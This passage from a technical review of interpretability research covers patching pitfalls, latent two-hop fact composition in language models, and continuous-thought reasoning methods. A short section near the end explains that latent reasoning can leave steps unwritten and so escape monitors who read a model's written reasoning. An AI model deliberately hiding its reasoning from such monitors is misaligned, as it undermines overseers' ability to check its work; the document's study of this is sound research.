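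The researchers also compared these heads with early heads that have no known role in the task, but the comparison was inconclusive because most of the control contrasts were too close to the computation's numerical noise. Their preregistered plan required every criterion to pass, so they treat the result as exploratory.

The small contrast shows only that a given output from the name mover has almost the same effect whatever the S-inhibition head does. Because the test forces the name mover's output, it can't detect the S-inhibition head's usual influence on where the name mover reads.

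When later heads are free to recompute, one head's measured effect can depend heavily on the state of another. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, studied two "negative name movers" in the same circuit, heads that push the model towards the wrong name. Corrupting one S-inhibition head halved the effects of both, from −1.25 to −0.62 and from −0.83 to −0.41. Effects measured in an otherwise unaltered model would therefore have been a poor guide to what these heads do when the S-inhibition head is corrupted.

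A formula fitted to single-site data cannot replace the extra runs. When Kadu and colleagues used a cubic formula to predict the contrasts, its typical error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for predicting zero every time.

### Components that make up for a loss

If removing a head barely changes the answer, the head may be unimportant, or other heads may have compensated for its loss. Researchers call this compensation self-repair, or the hydra effect. Noising experiments miss this OR arrangement, in which either the original head or the others can produce the answer.

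Restoring a head's output and corrupting it can have effects of very different sizes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested both on head 9 in layer 9, the strongest name mover in GPT-2 small. Restoring its clean output in a corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, while corrupting its output in a clean run lowered the difference by only 0.294. The head ranks first among the model's 144 heads on the first test and twelfth on the second.

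To find out which heads compensate, researchers have to remove the main heads first and then measure the others again. The effects below are the amounts by which corrupting each head lowers the logit difference, so a positive number means that the head helps:

| Head | Role | Effect in the intact model | Effect after ablating the name movers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 10, head 2 | Backup name mover | +0.05 | +0.31 |
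| Layer 11, head 2 | Backup name mover | −0.36 | +0.24 |
| Layer 10, head 7 | Negative name mover | −1.25 | +0.27 |

The first head seems to have almost no effect until the name movers are removed. The third compensates less obviously, by no longer pushing the output towards the wrong name. A search that scores each head once, in the intact model, would miss both changes.

The label "backup" can mislead too. Of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers, three had nearly the same effect whether or not the main heads were working. Like the main name mover, they scored much higher when restored than when corrupted. So a gap between the two scores shows that a head's effect depends on the rest of the model. It doesn't show that another head takes over when the first is corrupted.

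Interactions between groups can be larger still. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit contribute 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit is intact, but push towards the wrong name by 1.08 when it is ablated. The output of an ablated model is therefore not a reliable measure of what the remaining heads normally contribute.

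More similar prompts reduce these interactions because the patch changes less. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues only swapped the two names, the rankings from restoring and corrupting heads had a correlation of 0.919, compared with 0.509 when the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names. But with swapped names, the circuit's induction heads dropped out of the top 26, because their contribution depends almost entirely on the interaction. One of them had ranked second with the unrelated names. The researchers recommend reporting the interaction instead of choosing prompts to remove it.

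### Several routes to the same fact

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (June 2026) looks for redundancy across layers. The task is to complete prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German". The researchers tested LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 prompts each:

1. They found the earliest layer after which the vector at "Merkel" needs no more processing. To do this, they copied the vector from that layer into all later ones and checked whether the model still answered "German".
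2. They searched for a small set of layers that could produce such a vector. At each step they skipped as many layers as they could.
3. In the skipped layers, they inserted activations from a prompt about Bill Gates, so that those layers could not supply information about Merkel.

On average, the vector was ready after layer 5 in LLaMA and layer 8 in Qwen. Nearly all the paths needed several layers, but 33.1% of those in LLaMA and 78.6% of those in Qwen skipped at least one. The computation for a single fact is therefore spread over several layers, which need not be adjacent.

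When the researchers let the search continue into later layers, they found a different working path for 80.1% of facts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen. These paths were longer and ended around layers 14 and 18. For about a third of the prompts, the model could also answer using the start of one path and the end of the other. The greedy search took the longest possible skip each time without trying all combinations, so it probably missed other paths.

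If one path can replace another, showing that a layer is sufficient doesn't show that the model stores the fact there, and an ablation that has no effect doesn't show that the layer is unused. The experiment made the model use the alternative paths by blocking other layers, and the researchers say it is unclear whether these paths contribute to an ordinary run. This redundancy is good evidence that more than one route can work, but weaker evidence about which routes the model normally takes.

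The blocking method also affected where the alternative paths ended. In LLaMA, they ended at layer 14 on average when the researchers filled the skipped layers with information about Bill Gates, and at layer 18 when they used the model's own earlier vector. The length of the paths hardly changed, so the number of steps is better established than their location.

### Waking a dormant pathway

Compensation mostly hides components that matter. Patching can also make a component look important when the model doesn't use it, especially if the researcher replaces only the part of an activation along a chosen direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how this happens.

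Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is −1 on the base prompt and 1 on the donor prompt, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 on both prompts, but later layers would respond if it changed. Replacing the whole base activation with the donor activation has no effect on the output, because this changes only the number that later layers ignore.

Now suppose that the researcher patches only along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The rule for patching along a direction of length 1 is

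patched = base + (donor · v − base · v) v

The dot products are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so their difference is √2, and √2 × v = (1, 1). The patched activation is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). The second number is now 1, a value it had in neither prompt, and the output changes. The direction v combines information that doesn't affect the model's output with an unused pathway that can.

MLPs contain many such combinations. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity have no effect on its output. If an earlier head sends a signal past the MLP to a later head, the MLP also reads that signal. Some of the dimensions with no effect will then vary with the signal, and some that do affect the output could imitate the signal if something activated them.

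Makelov and colleagues found this when they looked for the indirect-object circuit's signal about the position of the repeated name. They used distributed alignment search, which optimises a direction until patching it changes the model's answer as intended. They ran the search on the neurons of the MLP in layer 8, which contributes little to the task, and on the residual stream just after it. The table shows how far each patch reduced the logit difference. A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

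| What the researchers patched | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, "ignored" means that the name movers' queries can't read it. Removing the ignored part of the direction changes the effect little in the residual stream but eliminates most of it in the MLP. Replacing the entire MLP activation even strengthens the correct answer slightly. The researchers also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding one is little evidence of what the MLP learned.

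The MLP may contain two useful signals that normally cancel out, and the patch may have separated them. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because the cancellation would have to be nearly exact in one MLP after another. They recommend looking for directions in the residual stream, which carries everything that earlier layers send to later ones at that position. Researchers should also check which components write to a direction and which read from it.

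### The reply to the illusion argument

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that the next component ignores. A direction that captures this variation can therefore have a large part that the next component ignores and still describe something real about the network.

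Wu and colleagues' main example is a toy network from the original paper. It turns an input *x* into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is *x*. The third number carries the signal. Patching it from a run with x = 5 into one with x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. But when they removed the part of this direction that the output ignores, the patch raised the output only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the original change. By this test, the correct direction would also count as an illusion.

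The 20% discrepancy arises because removing the ignored part also shortens the direction, from (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the patching rule needs a direction of length 1. Rescaling the direction removes the discrepancy, although Wu and colleagues write that it would increase it. The patched hidden numbers become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. This doesn't show that the test works, because patching the sum of the first two numbers, the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider misleading, also gives 5 before and after the same removal and rescaling. The toy network has only one output, so this test can't distinguish the two directions.

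Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. Patching the MLP direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7% but changed the name the model predicted in only 4.2% of cases. They argue that the search therefore failed to find the relevant variable, so the result doesn't convincingly show that a successful search can mislead. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often contribute to the same task and that three components with effects of this size could together change the answer.

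The original paper also reports misleading directions for factual recall, such as one that changes the model's answer for the location of the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. Wu and colleagues point out that the researchers derived each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction that simply makes the model say "Rome" would pass this test. A fair test would train on many facts and evaluate on others. This criticism doesn't apply to the indirect-object experiment, which used new names and sentences for evaluation.

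Both groups find that the MLP in layer 8 carries little usable information about name position and that the residual stream carries much more. They disagree mainly about what a successful patch should establish. An unusual pathway may be good enough to control the model, but a claim about how the model normally works needs evidence that the pathway is active without the patch.

### More than one mechanism can fit

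Better interventions can rule out a rival explanation only if that explanation predicts a different result. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched for cases in which incompatible explanations pass the same tests perfectly. They trained very small MLPs on logic tasks so that they could list all or nearly all of the candidate explanations.

One network with two hidden layers of three neurons computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Even this function has more than one natural algorithm. A network could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. It could instead check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and output true if either holds.

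The researchers first searched the network for circuits, meaning parts that compute XOR correctly on their own, and found 85. They then assigned a logic gate to each neuron in a circuit, requiring only that the neuron's activity be consistent with the gate. On average, each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations.

They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate values. They found 159 matches with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm. A perfect score therefore did not show which algorithm the network used or where its intermediate values were.

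The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate, and Méloux and colleagues see no good reason to reject an explanation only because it uses one more neuron. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of interpretations, up to about four functions.

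These results may not apply directly to language models. The networks were not transformers, and their task had only two true-or-false inputs, which gave researchers just four basic cases to tell the candidate explanations apart. Researchers can test a language model on endless new prompts, and each can rule out more explanations. But nobody can list every possible explanation for a language model's behaviour, so even if one gets a perfect score, others that no one has considered may fit equally well.

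Donor controls help rule out specific rival explanations, such as a copied answer or a position in a list. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, and testing it against several independent criteria. Researchers can also claim less. If two explanations predict the same effects for every intervention that matters to the user, researchers may not need to choose between them.

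### Which claims are most at risk

The same limitation can be serious for one kind of claim and minor for another:

| Limitation | Routing | Composition | Latent computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects change with another component's state | The connection still carries the information in the tested runs, but its importance may differ elsewhere | Most serious here, because single-site patching can miss an interaction entirely | A swap may work with one question and fail with another |
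| Other components compensate | A harmless knockout doesn't show that the model ignores the connection | A necessary step may look optional | A harmless ablation doesn't show that the model ignores the value |
| The patch wakes a dormant pathway | A component may seem to carry a signal that really passes it by | The circuit may gain a false step | Most serious here, because the patch may create the variable that the researcher wanted to find |
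| Several mechanisms fit | Least serious if the claim names only a connection and its content | The order or type of the steps may be uncertain | Different intermediate values may explain the same answers |

Most of these objections apply only weakly to the relay heads in the image experiments. Blocking the heads changed the answer, so the rest of the model did not fully compensate for their loss. The transfer replaced everything the heads read from the shape word, rather than a direction chosen by a search. These results strongly support the claim that the heads route information, although how much each head contributes could still depend on the others.

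Mazaheri's patches at layer 39 replaced the whole residual-stream vector with one from a real run, so they couldn't combine an ignored direction with a dormant one as in the two-number example. The inserted vector could still conflict with the rest of the base run, so the comparison with other wrong answers was necessary.

Swaps with the Jacobian lens carry a greater risk of activating a dormant pathway, because they change two chosen directions. Making the swaps in the residual stream reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The best evidence against a dormant pathway comes from the arithmetic prompt, where the effect of inserting 63 depended on which intermediate value it replaced. A pathway that only imitated one answer couldn't produce that result. The two-hop swaps don't provide equally direct evidence, because each new intermediate value had a single expected answer.

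## Two-hop questions: inference or shortcut

The spider prompt is a two-hop question. One fact links webs to spiders, and another links spiders to the number 8. Two-hop questions are the most studied case of possible latent computation, and researchers still disagree about how models answer them.

Take "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which a good model completes with "Yoko Ono". The bridge entity is John Lennon. There are three main accounts of how a model could reach the answer:

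| Account | How the model gets "Yoko Ono" | When it should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | It recalls John Lennon, then recalls Lennon's spouse | When the model doesn't know one of the facts, or recalls Lennon too late |
| Memorised association | It has often seen "Imagine" near "Yoko Ono" | When the subject and the answer never appeared together in training |
| Parallel clues | "Imagine" favours names connected with the song, "spouse" favours famous spouses, and "Yoko Ono" fits both | When the clues together favour a wrong answer |

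The clue-based account extends the additive mechanism that Chughtai and colleagues found for single facts. A model could use several of these methods on the same question, so evidence for one doesn't rule out the others.

### Testing each hop separately

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) looked for the two hops separately in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It used 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

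The test of the first hop used the logit lens to read the activation at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the log-probability of the first token of Stevie Wonder's name. It then compared this with the log-probability of the same token when the prompt named "Thriller" instead. If the model had not identified the singer, "Superstition" would give the higher score only about half the time.

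For the second hop, they changed the activation slightly in the direction that most increased the recall score:

x_new = x + α × ∇recall(x)

Here *x* is the activation, ∇recall(x) is the gradient of the score and α is the size of the change. If the model uses Stevie Wonder to find the mother, a small increase in α should bring its output closer to its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The table gives the share of prompts that passed each test at the best layer:

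| Test | By chance | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right song raises recall of the singer | 50% | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| More recall brings the output closer to the one-hop output | 50% | 64% | 65% | 61% |

The first hop became clearer in larger models, but the second did not. In the 7B model, at most 46% of prompts passed both tests, compared with 25% by chance. The results varied widely between kinds of question. In the 70B model, 12 of the 52 kinds exceeded the threshold for strong evidence of both hops. Yang and colleagues say the two-step pathway occurred more than 80% of the time in these cases, but their threshold for the combined tests was 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%.

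These results moderately support the lookup account. The first test shows only that the bridge entity is readable. The second shows that the entity has some influence, but measures only the direction of the effect, not its size. Parallel clues could produce a positive result too, because an activation more like "Stevie Wonder" might directly favour the names of Wonder's relatives. The tests also included prompts that the models answered incorrectly, so the results don't show how the models reached their correct answers.

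### Removing shortcuts from the questions

Researchers can choose questions that a model is less likely to answer from a memorised association. Suppose a model has to name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984, but the model could answer "United States" without using it, just because the actor and the country often appear together. In one older set of two-hop questions, 85% of subject-answer pairs occurred together somewhere in a single public text collection.

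Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built a set of 7,232 questions whose subject and answer never occurred together in about 4.8 billion documents. They discarded any question that a model could answer from an incomplete prompt, such as one that mentions "the person" without giving a name. They also discarded answers in which the model wrote out the bridge entity. On what remained, they calculated

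latent composability = (two-hop questions answered correctly) / (two-hop questions for which the model knows both facts)

They tested 41 models. These are the scores of the two best:

| Bridge entity | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All types | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The overall scores are low mainly because about 96% of the questions have a year as the bridge entity. Without the precautions against shortcuts, but with the same mix of question types, the average score across models was about three times as high, so shortcuts can account for much of a model's apparent skill.

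High scores on the country questions are strong evidence against memorised association, but not conclusive, because the researchers couldn't search those models' training data. They could search the training data of OLMo 7B, an open model, and track the model through 557 saved stages of training. At some point, OLMo had learned both facts for 110 suitable questions. It answered 13 of these correctly at some stage, 12 of them only after learning both facts. The subject and the answer never appeared in the same training sequence, so OLMo couldn't have learned the pair directly.

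The precautions don't rule out parallel clues. When a question asks for the national anthem of the country where a Norwegian university is located, the university's name could favour everything Norwegian and "national anthem" could favour anthems, together favouring Norway's anthem, much as in Nanda's example of France and Paris. Testing incomplete prompts detects a clue that is enough on its own, but not two clues that are enough only in combination.

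The gap between countries and years also has several possible explanations. Years may provide weaker clues, or models may fail to recall them. In Mistral 7B, the bridge entity was readable more often when it was a country. Yang and colleagues suggest that facts about countries appear together more often in training data. Right and wrong answers alone can't distinguish these explanations, because each would produce the same scores.

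### Moving a late activation back

Failures are informative when a model knows both facts. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied such failures in six open models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters. They first removed questions that a model could answer from an incomplete prompt such as "The spouse of Imagine is".

The researchers used a method called Patchscopes to find when each entity appears. It inserts an activation into a different prompt so that the model generates text describing what the activation encodes. This prompt contains descriptions like "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East" and ends with a placeholder, "x". The researchers replace the activation at "x" with the one they are studying and check whether the model writes, say, "John Lennon".

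On correctly answered questions, the bridge entity usually became readable at the end of the first-hop phrase (here, at "Imagine") before the answer became readable at the final token. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the average depth was 7.7 for the bridge entity and 16.9 for the answer. This order fits the lookup account, but it also leaves fewer layers for the second lookup.

To test whether the models were running out of layers, the researchers introduced back-patching:

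1. Run the prompt and save the activation at one position in a late layer.
2. Run the same prompt again and put the saved activation at the same position in an earlier layer.
3. Let the remaining layers compute as usual.

Suppose "John Lennon" forms in layer 20, but only layers 10 to 18 can retrieve Lennon's spouse. The model stores both facts but retrieves the first too late to use the second. Copying the activation from layer 20 to layer 9 sends "John Lennon" through the layers that can retrieve "Yoko Ono". The patch adds nothing from another prompt, so it can help only by letting the model process its own intermediate result again.

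Back-patching repaired 32% to 66% of failures, depending on the model and the position. The timing in LLaMA 3 8B also fits this explanation:

| Average layer in LLaMA 3 8B | Correct answers | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity first readable at the end of the first-hop phrase | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Important information first detected moving to the final token | 10.2 | 7.5 |

In failures, the information tended to leave for the final token before the bridge entity was readable. In correct answers, it left afterwards.

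The pattern did not hold in two of the six models, where the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in failures than in correct answers. Biran and colleagues also used a lenient criterion for repairs, counting a success if any combination of source and target layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such combinations, so some repairs may have happened by chance. In the LLaMA models, back-patching worked slightly better at the final token than at the end of the first-hop phrase, which suggests that the second hop can also come too late.

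Even so, back-patching supports the lookup account better than it supports memorised association. If the model failed because it had not memorised an association between "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono", a second pass would be unlikely to produce the answer. Parallel clues are harder to rule out, because a second pass could strengthen them too.

### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

If a model always looks up the facts in order, the bridge entity should appear before the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested this in GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four hops. Like Biran and colleagues, they used Patchscopes to find the earliest layer at which each entity became readable. They compared the first bridge entity at the subject with the final answer at the last token. The table covers questions that Llama 3 answered correctly and for which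 both entities were readable:

| Number of hops | Questions | Answer readable before the first bridge entity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37.2% |
| 3 | 185 | 46.0% |
| 4 | 116 | 69.8% |

On two-hop questions, the bridge entity appeared on average around layer 4.6 and the answer around layer 10.1. Liu and colleagues write that these questions show no inversion, which is true of the averages, but in more than a third of the individual questions the answer appeared before the bridge entity. On four-hop questions, the average order reversed in Llama 3, with the answer at layer 4.2 and the first bridge entity at 5.6. In GPT-J, the first bridge entity still came about four layers before the answer.

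They propose that a model recalls facts along several paths at once. One path goes from fact to fact, but the model can also recall the answer directly at the final token, using the wording of the question. They call this early recall an "intuition-like signal" and suggest that deeper attention layers then select the relevant information. In this explanation, associations and clues play a larger role, though the model may still look facts up. It also fits earlier work, cited in their paper, in which models still answered some multi-hop questions after researchers had removed the first fact.

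But an early answer may be readable without having much effect. To test this, Liu and colleagues added noise to the subject's embedding, recorded the resulting activations, and inserted them one at a time into a normal run. In GPT-J, changing early activations at the last few tokens had a larger effect than changing them at the subject, but in Llama 3 it had a much smaller effect. So Llama 3, which shows the clearest inversion, seems to depend less on the early signal.

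Patchscopes can also make an answer seem to form earlier than it did. If researchers insert an early activation into an early layer of the new prompt, the remaining layers process it further. An activation that represents only "Lennon's spouse" might then lead the model to write "Yoko Ono", although the original run had not yet computed the name at that point. This problem affects the timings that Biran and colleagues reported.

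The inversion results are good evidence that entities don't become readable in a fixed order, but weaker evidence that the model uses the early answer. Liu and colleagues reinterpret back-patching as strengthening the early recall of the answer, instead of giving the model more layers to use a bridge entity that appears late. Patching in "John Lennon" from an unrelated sentence would help decide between the two explanations, because that activation would supply the bridge entity without any progress the model had made on the question about the spouse.

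### Dallas, Texas, Austin

A model may use both a lookup and a shortcut on the same question. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They replaced the model's MLPs with an approximation made of 30 million features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Keeping the attention weights fixed, they traced how these features affected one another and the answer.

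In one path, "Dallas" activated "Texas", which combined with "capital" to produce "Austin". A more direct path, which Lindsey and colleagues call a "shortcut", ran beside it. They then tested the two-step path by changing features in the original model:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" became weaker, and the model named other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | Features that promote naming a capital became weaker, but "Texas" hardly changed |
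| Suppress the features that promote naming a capital | The model gave an answer that was not a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answered "Sacramento" |

The last result shows that the state affects the answer, since a memorised association between "Dallas" and "Austin" would not produce "Sacramento". Parallel clues could still produce it if one makes things in California more likely, another makes capitals more likely, and the model adds the two effects. The swaps and depth comparisons in Sonnet 4.5, described earlier, are better evidence for a second lookup because they separate the effects of the bridge entity from those of the answer.

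The experiments also don't show how much the shortcut contributes. Suppressing "Dallas" interferes with both paths, so it can't separate their effects. A correct answer could come mostly from the shortcut, even though changing "Texas" has a strong enough effect to override it. The example isn't representative, because Lindsey and colleagues selected it from their successful cases. Their tracing method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

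### From memorising to lookup

Outside researchers can't control which associations a commercial model's training data contain. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by training small transformers on made-up facts about 2,000 entities, with 20 facts each. The training data included all 40,000 facts, along with two-hop questions built from 95% of them. The other 5% appeared only as single facts.

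After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned more than 99% of its training examples but answered at most 9.2% of new two-hop questions. After roughly 50 times as many steps, it answered new questions combining facts from the 95% almost perfectly. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

To find out what had changed, Wang and colleagues replaced activations with ones from slightly altered questions. In the final model, the lower layers computed the bridge entity by layer 5 of 8, and the upper layers used it to compute the answer. Before grokking, replacing the activation that held the bridge entity had very little effect, so the model was probably relying on memorised answers.

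Yet the bridge entity was readable at that position throughout grokking, and the answers to the training questions stayed correct, so neither could reveal the change from memorising to lookup. Testing new combinations revealed it in this case because the researchers knew exactly what the model had seen.

They explain the change by how much each method has to store. The training data contained 273,600 two-hop questions, or 7.2 for every fact used to build them. Memorising these and the 40,000 single facts requires about 314,000 entries. A lookup requires at most 80,000, because it stores one copy of each fact in the lower layers and another in the upper layers. Training included a penalty on large weights, which favours the method that stores less. More two-hop questions per fact made the change happen sooner, but increasing the number of facts and questions together did not.

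The lookup never worked on questions built from the other 5% of facts, even after 2 million steps. No training question had used these facts as a second hop, so training did not push the model to store them in its upper layers. The model did better at comparing an attribute of two entities, such as their ages. It could retrieve both values in parallel in the lower layers, so it could also compare entities whose values it had learned only as single facts.

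### Why knowing both facts is not enough

In August 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, used a similar setup to find out which missing experience causes the failures. The model knew every fact by itself, but only some had appeared in its two-hop training questions:

| First fact used in two-hop training | Second fact used in two-hop training | Result on new questions |
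|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect accuracy |
| No | Yes | Accuracy rose later in training |
| Yes | No | Near chance |
| No | No | Near chance |

The failures thus depended on the second fact. Success also depended on whether the model represented the bridge entity the same way regardless of which fact led to it. To test this, the researchers took the entity's activation from a single-fact question and inserted it into a two-hop question that reached the same entity through a different fact. Early in training, the swap often changed the model's answer. Accuracy on new questions rose as the representations became interchangeable.

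This doesn't explain why the second lookup still failed for some facts. Zhang and colleagues argue that training on single facts teaches the upper layers a different task from the one they need for two-hop questions. When the question is simply who Lennon's spouse is, the lower layers can find "Yoko Ono", and the upper layers only have to turn it into an output. In a two-hop question, the upper layers receive "John Lennon" and have to find the spouse themselves, which they can't do if they have only ever received that fact as an answer the lower layers had already found.

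In support of this explanation, a linear formula predicted the final activation from layer 5 almost perfectly on single-fact questions, but much less well on two-hop questions. This suggests that the upper layers compute more on two-hop questions, but it doesn't show what they compute. In a more direct test, only the upper layers were trained on the missing facts, with internal vectors instead of words as input. Accuracy on the failing questions rose substantially, although this extra training included no two-hop questions.

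The researchers also trained a looped model, in which the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four. This lets the model reuse its first-pass lookup on the bridge entity, much as back-patching sends a late activation through earlier layers. The looped model answered 97% of questions correctly when only the second fact was new to two-hop training, and 84% when both facts were new. On ordinary-language questions from an online database, the scores were 79% and 66%.

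Looping may be less effective in other conditions. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested questions whose bridge entity had never appeared in any two-hop training example. Both a standard and a looped transformer answered almost none of them. In a new design, the second pass receives the bridge entity from the first as a token embedding, the form in which words normally enter the network. Two of the design's three versions answered almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answers. When they were trained to predict every token, as language models are, accuracy rose and then fell. The second hop failed even though the model could still recall both facts.

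These experiments show that transformers can learn to look up two facts in sequence, and why storing both may not be enough to answer a two-hop question. They don't show how often large models use sequential lookup. A large model has probably used some facts as a second hop far more often than others, which may help explain why the 2024 models did so much better with countries than with years.

### Answering without written reasoning

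Models perform much better when they can write out the bridge entity. On the questions designed to exclude shortcuts, GPT-4o scored 92.8% when it wrote out its reasoning and 7.6% when it did not. Writing out the reasoning splits a two-hop question into two single-hop questions. The bridge entity is then already in the text, so the model can begin the second lookup in its early layers.

The November 2026 edition of *Physics of Language Models* tested a simpler case in which the prompt supplies all the facts. The prompt gives three people's birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another. The model then has to give a birth year without first naming the person who links the two facts. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

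Even research models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably do better than guessing. The 8B transformers reached about 50% when the prompt contained only the facts and the question, but most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of background text were added. Since the facts were in the prompt, poor memory for facts can't explain the result. These models are much smaller than the leading ones, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so neither result sets a limit on what current frontier models can do.

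The ability matters for monitoring because people often check a model's reasoning by reading what it writes, and latent reasoning is less visible, as Yang and colleagues point out. A reader can check the year if a model has to write "1984" before it can name the host of the Olympics, but the year may never appear if the model can find the host directly.

A model that has memorised a shortcut from "Imagine" to "Yoko Ono" can skip the written step only for pairs it has seen, whereas a model that can look up both facts internally can also combine facts that never appeared together in training. A high score on familiar questions could therefore overstate how much reasoning a model can do without writing it out, while a low score on one type of question could understate it.

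A model that writes out some of its reasoning can still leave steps unwritten. *Physics of Language Models* notes that a model that takes two hops per written step could reason twice as deep as one that takes a single hop, with the same amount of writing. On a four-hop question, the two-hop model would write only the second of the three intermediate values, and a reader would have to infer the first and third or look for them in the model's activations.

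## Reasoning in hidden vectors: storage or computation

Writing out a bridge entity such as "John Lennon" lets a model begin the second lookup in its first layer. Some models can also start again at the first layer without writing anything, by using the vector at the end of one pass through the layers as the input to the next pass. Researchers call these vectors continuous thoughts, or latent tokens.

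Within a single pass, an intermediate value has to form early enough for later layers to use it, but when a vector is fed back into the first layer, every layer can use it. The role of such a vector is less clear. It could store an intermediate value, the network could carry out a step at its position, or it could just give the network one more position to work in.

### Coconut and CODI

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced a method called Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought". A trained model answers a question like this:

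1. It reads the question and a marker that opens the latent phase.
2. It takes the final-layer vector at the marker. Normally the unembedding would turn this vector into scores for words, but here it becomes the input embedding at the next position.
3. The layers process this input, reading from the question and any earlier vectors through attention. The result becomes the input at the position after that.
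4. After a fixed number of vectors, a second marker closes the latent phase and the model writes its answer.

Training starts with written reasoning. The researchers then replace the first written step with one or more vectors, later the first two steps, and so on until no written steps are left. The model is scored only on the remaining text. Hao and colleagues point out that this trains the vectors to help predict what comes next, not to compress the steps they replaced, so a step's vector may not contain that step's result.

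CODI, which Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *CODI*, runs in almost the same way, except that a small MLP adjusts each vector before it goes back in. The training is different. One model learns to answer both with written steps (the teacher) and with six vectors (the student), and a third term pulls the two together:

loss = α × teacher loss + β × student loss + γ × distance between their activations

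The distance is measured at every layer, but only at the token just before the answer, so the six vectors can hold anything that produces the right activations there. Shen and colleagues leave the last written step out of training because the teacher could copy the answer from it.

With GPT-2 small, CODI correctly answered 43.7% of GSM8k, a standard set of school mathematics problems. A model trained to write its reasoning scored 44.1%, and one trained to answer directly scored 19.1%.

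### More positions or more depth

Extra positions alone don't give a transformer more sequential steps. Attention can move information to a later position but never to a lower layer, so in a model with L layers, every path from the question to the answer passes through at most L layers, however long the prompt is. Ten extra positions can work on ten sums at once, but if each sum needs the result of the previous one, all ten sums must still be computed within those L layers.

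Feeding a vector back removes this limit, because the output of the last layer becomes the input to the first. With *k* vectors,

longest path = L × (k + 1)

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so six hidden vectors allow a path of up to 84 layers, though a model may not learn to use that length. Six meaningless tokens leave the path at 12 layers. Written reasoning lengthens the path as the vectors do, but each written token passes on only the choice of one word, and a vector can pass on more.

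### Tokens with no content

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed what extra positions can do without any feedback. In its main task, a model sees a list of short digit strings and has to say whether any three of them add up to a multiple of 10 in every digit position. For 05, 75, 22 and 13 the answer is yes, because the last three give 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10.

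The model could solve this by giving each pair of strings its own dot. One layer would compute each pair's sum at its dot, and the next would check whether a third string completes the sum. The number of pairs grows quickly with the length of the list, but the number of layers doesn't, because the model can process all the pairs in parallel.

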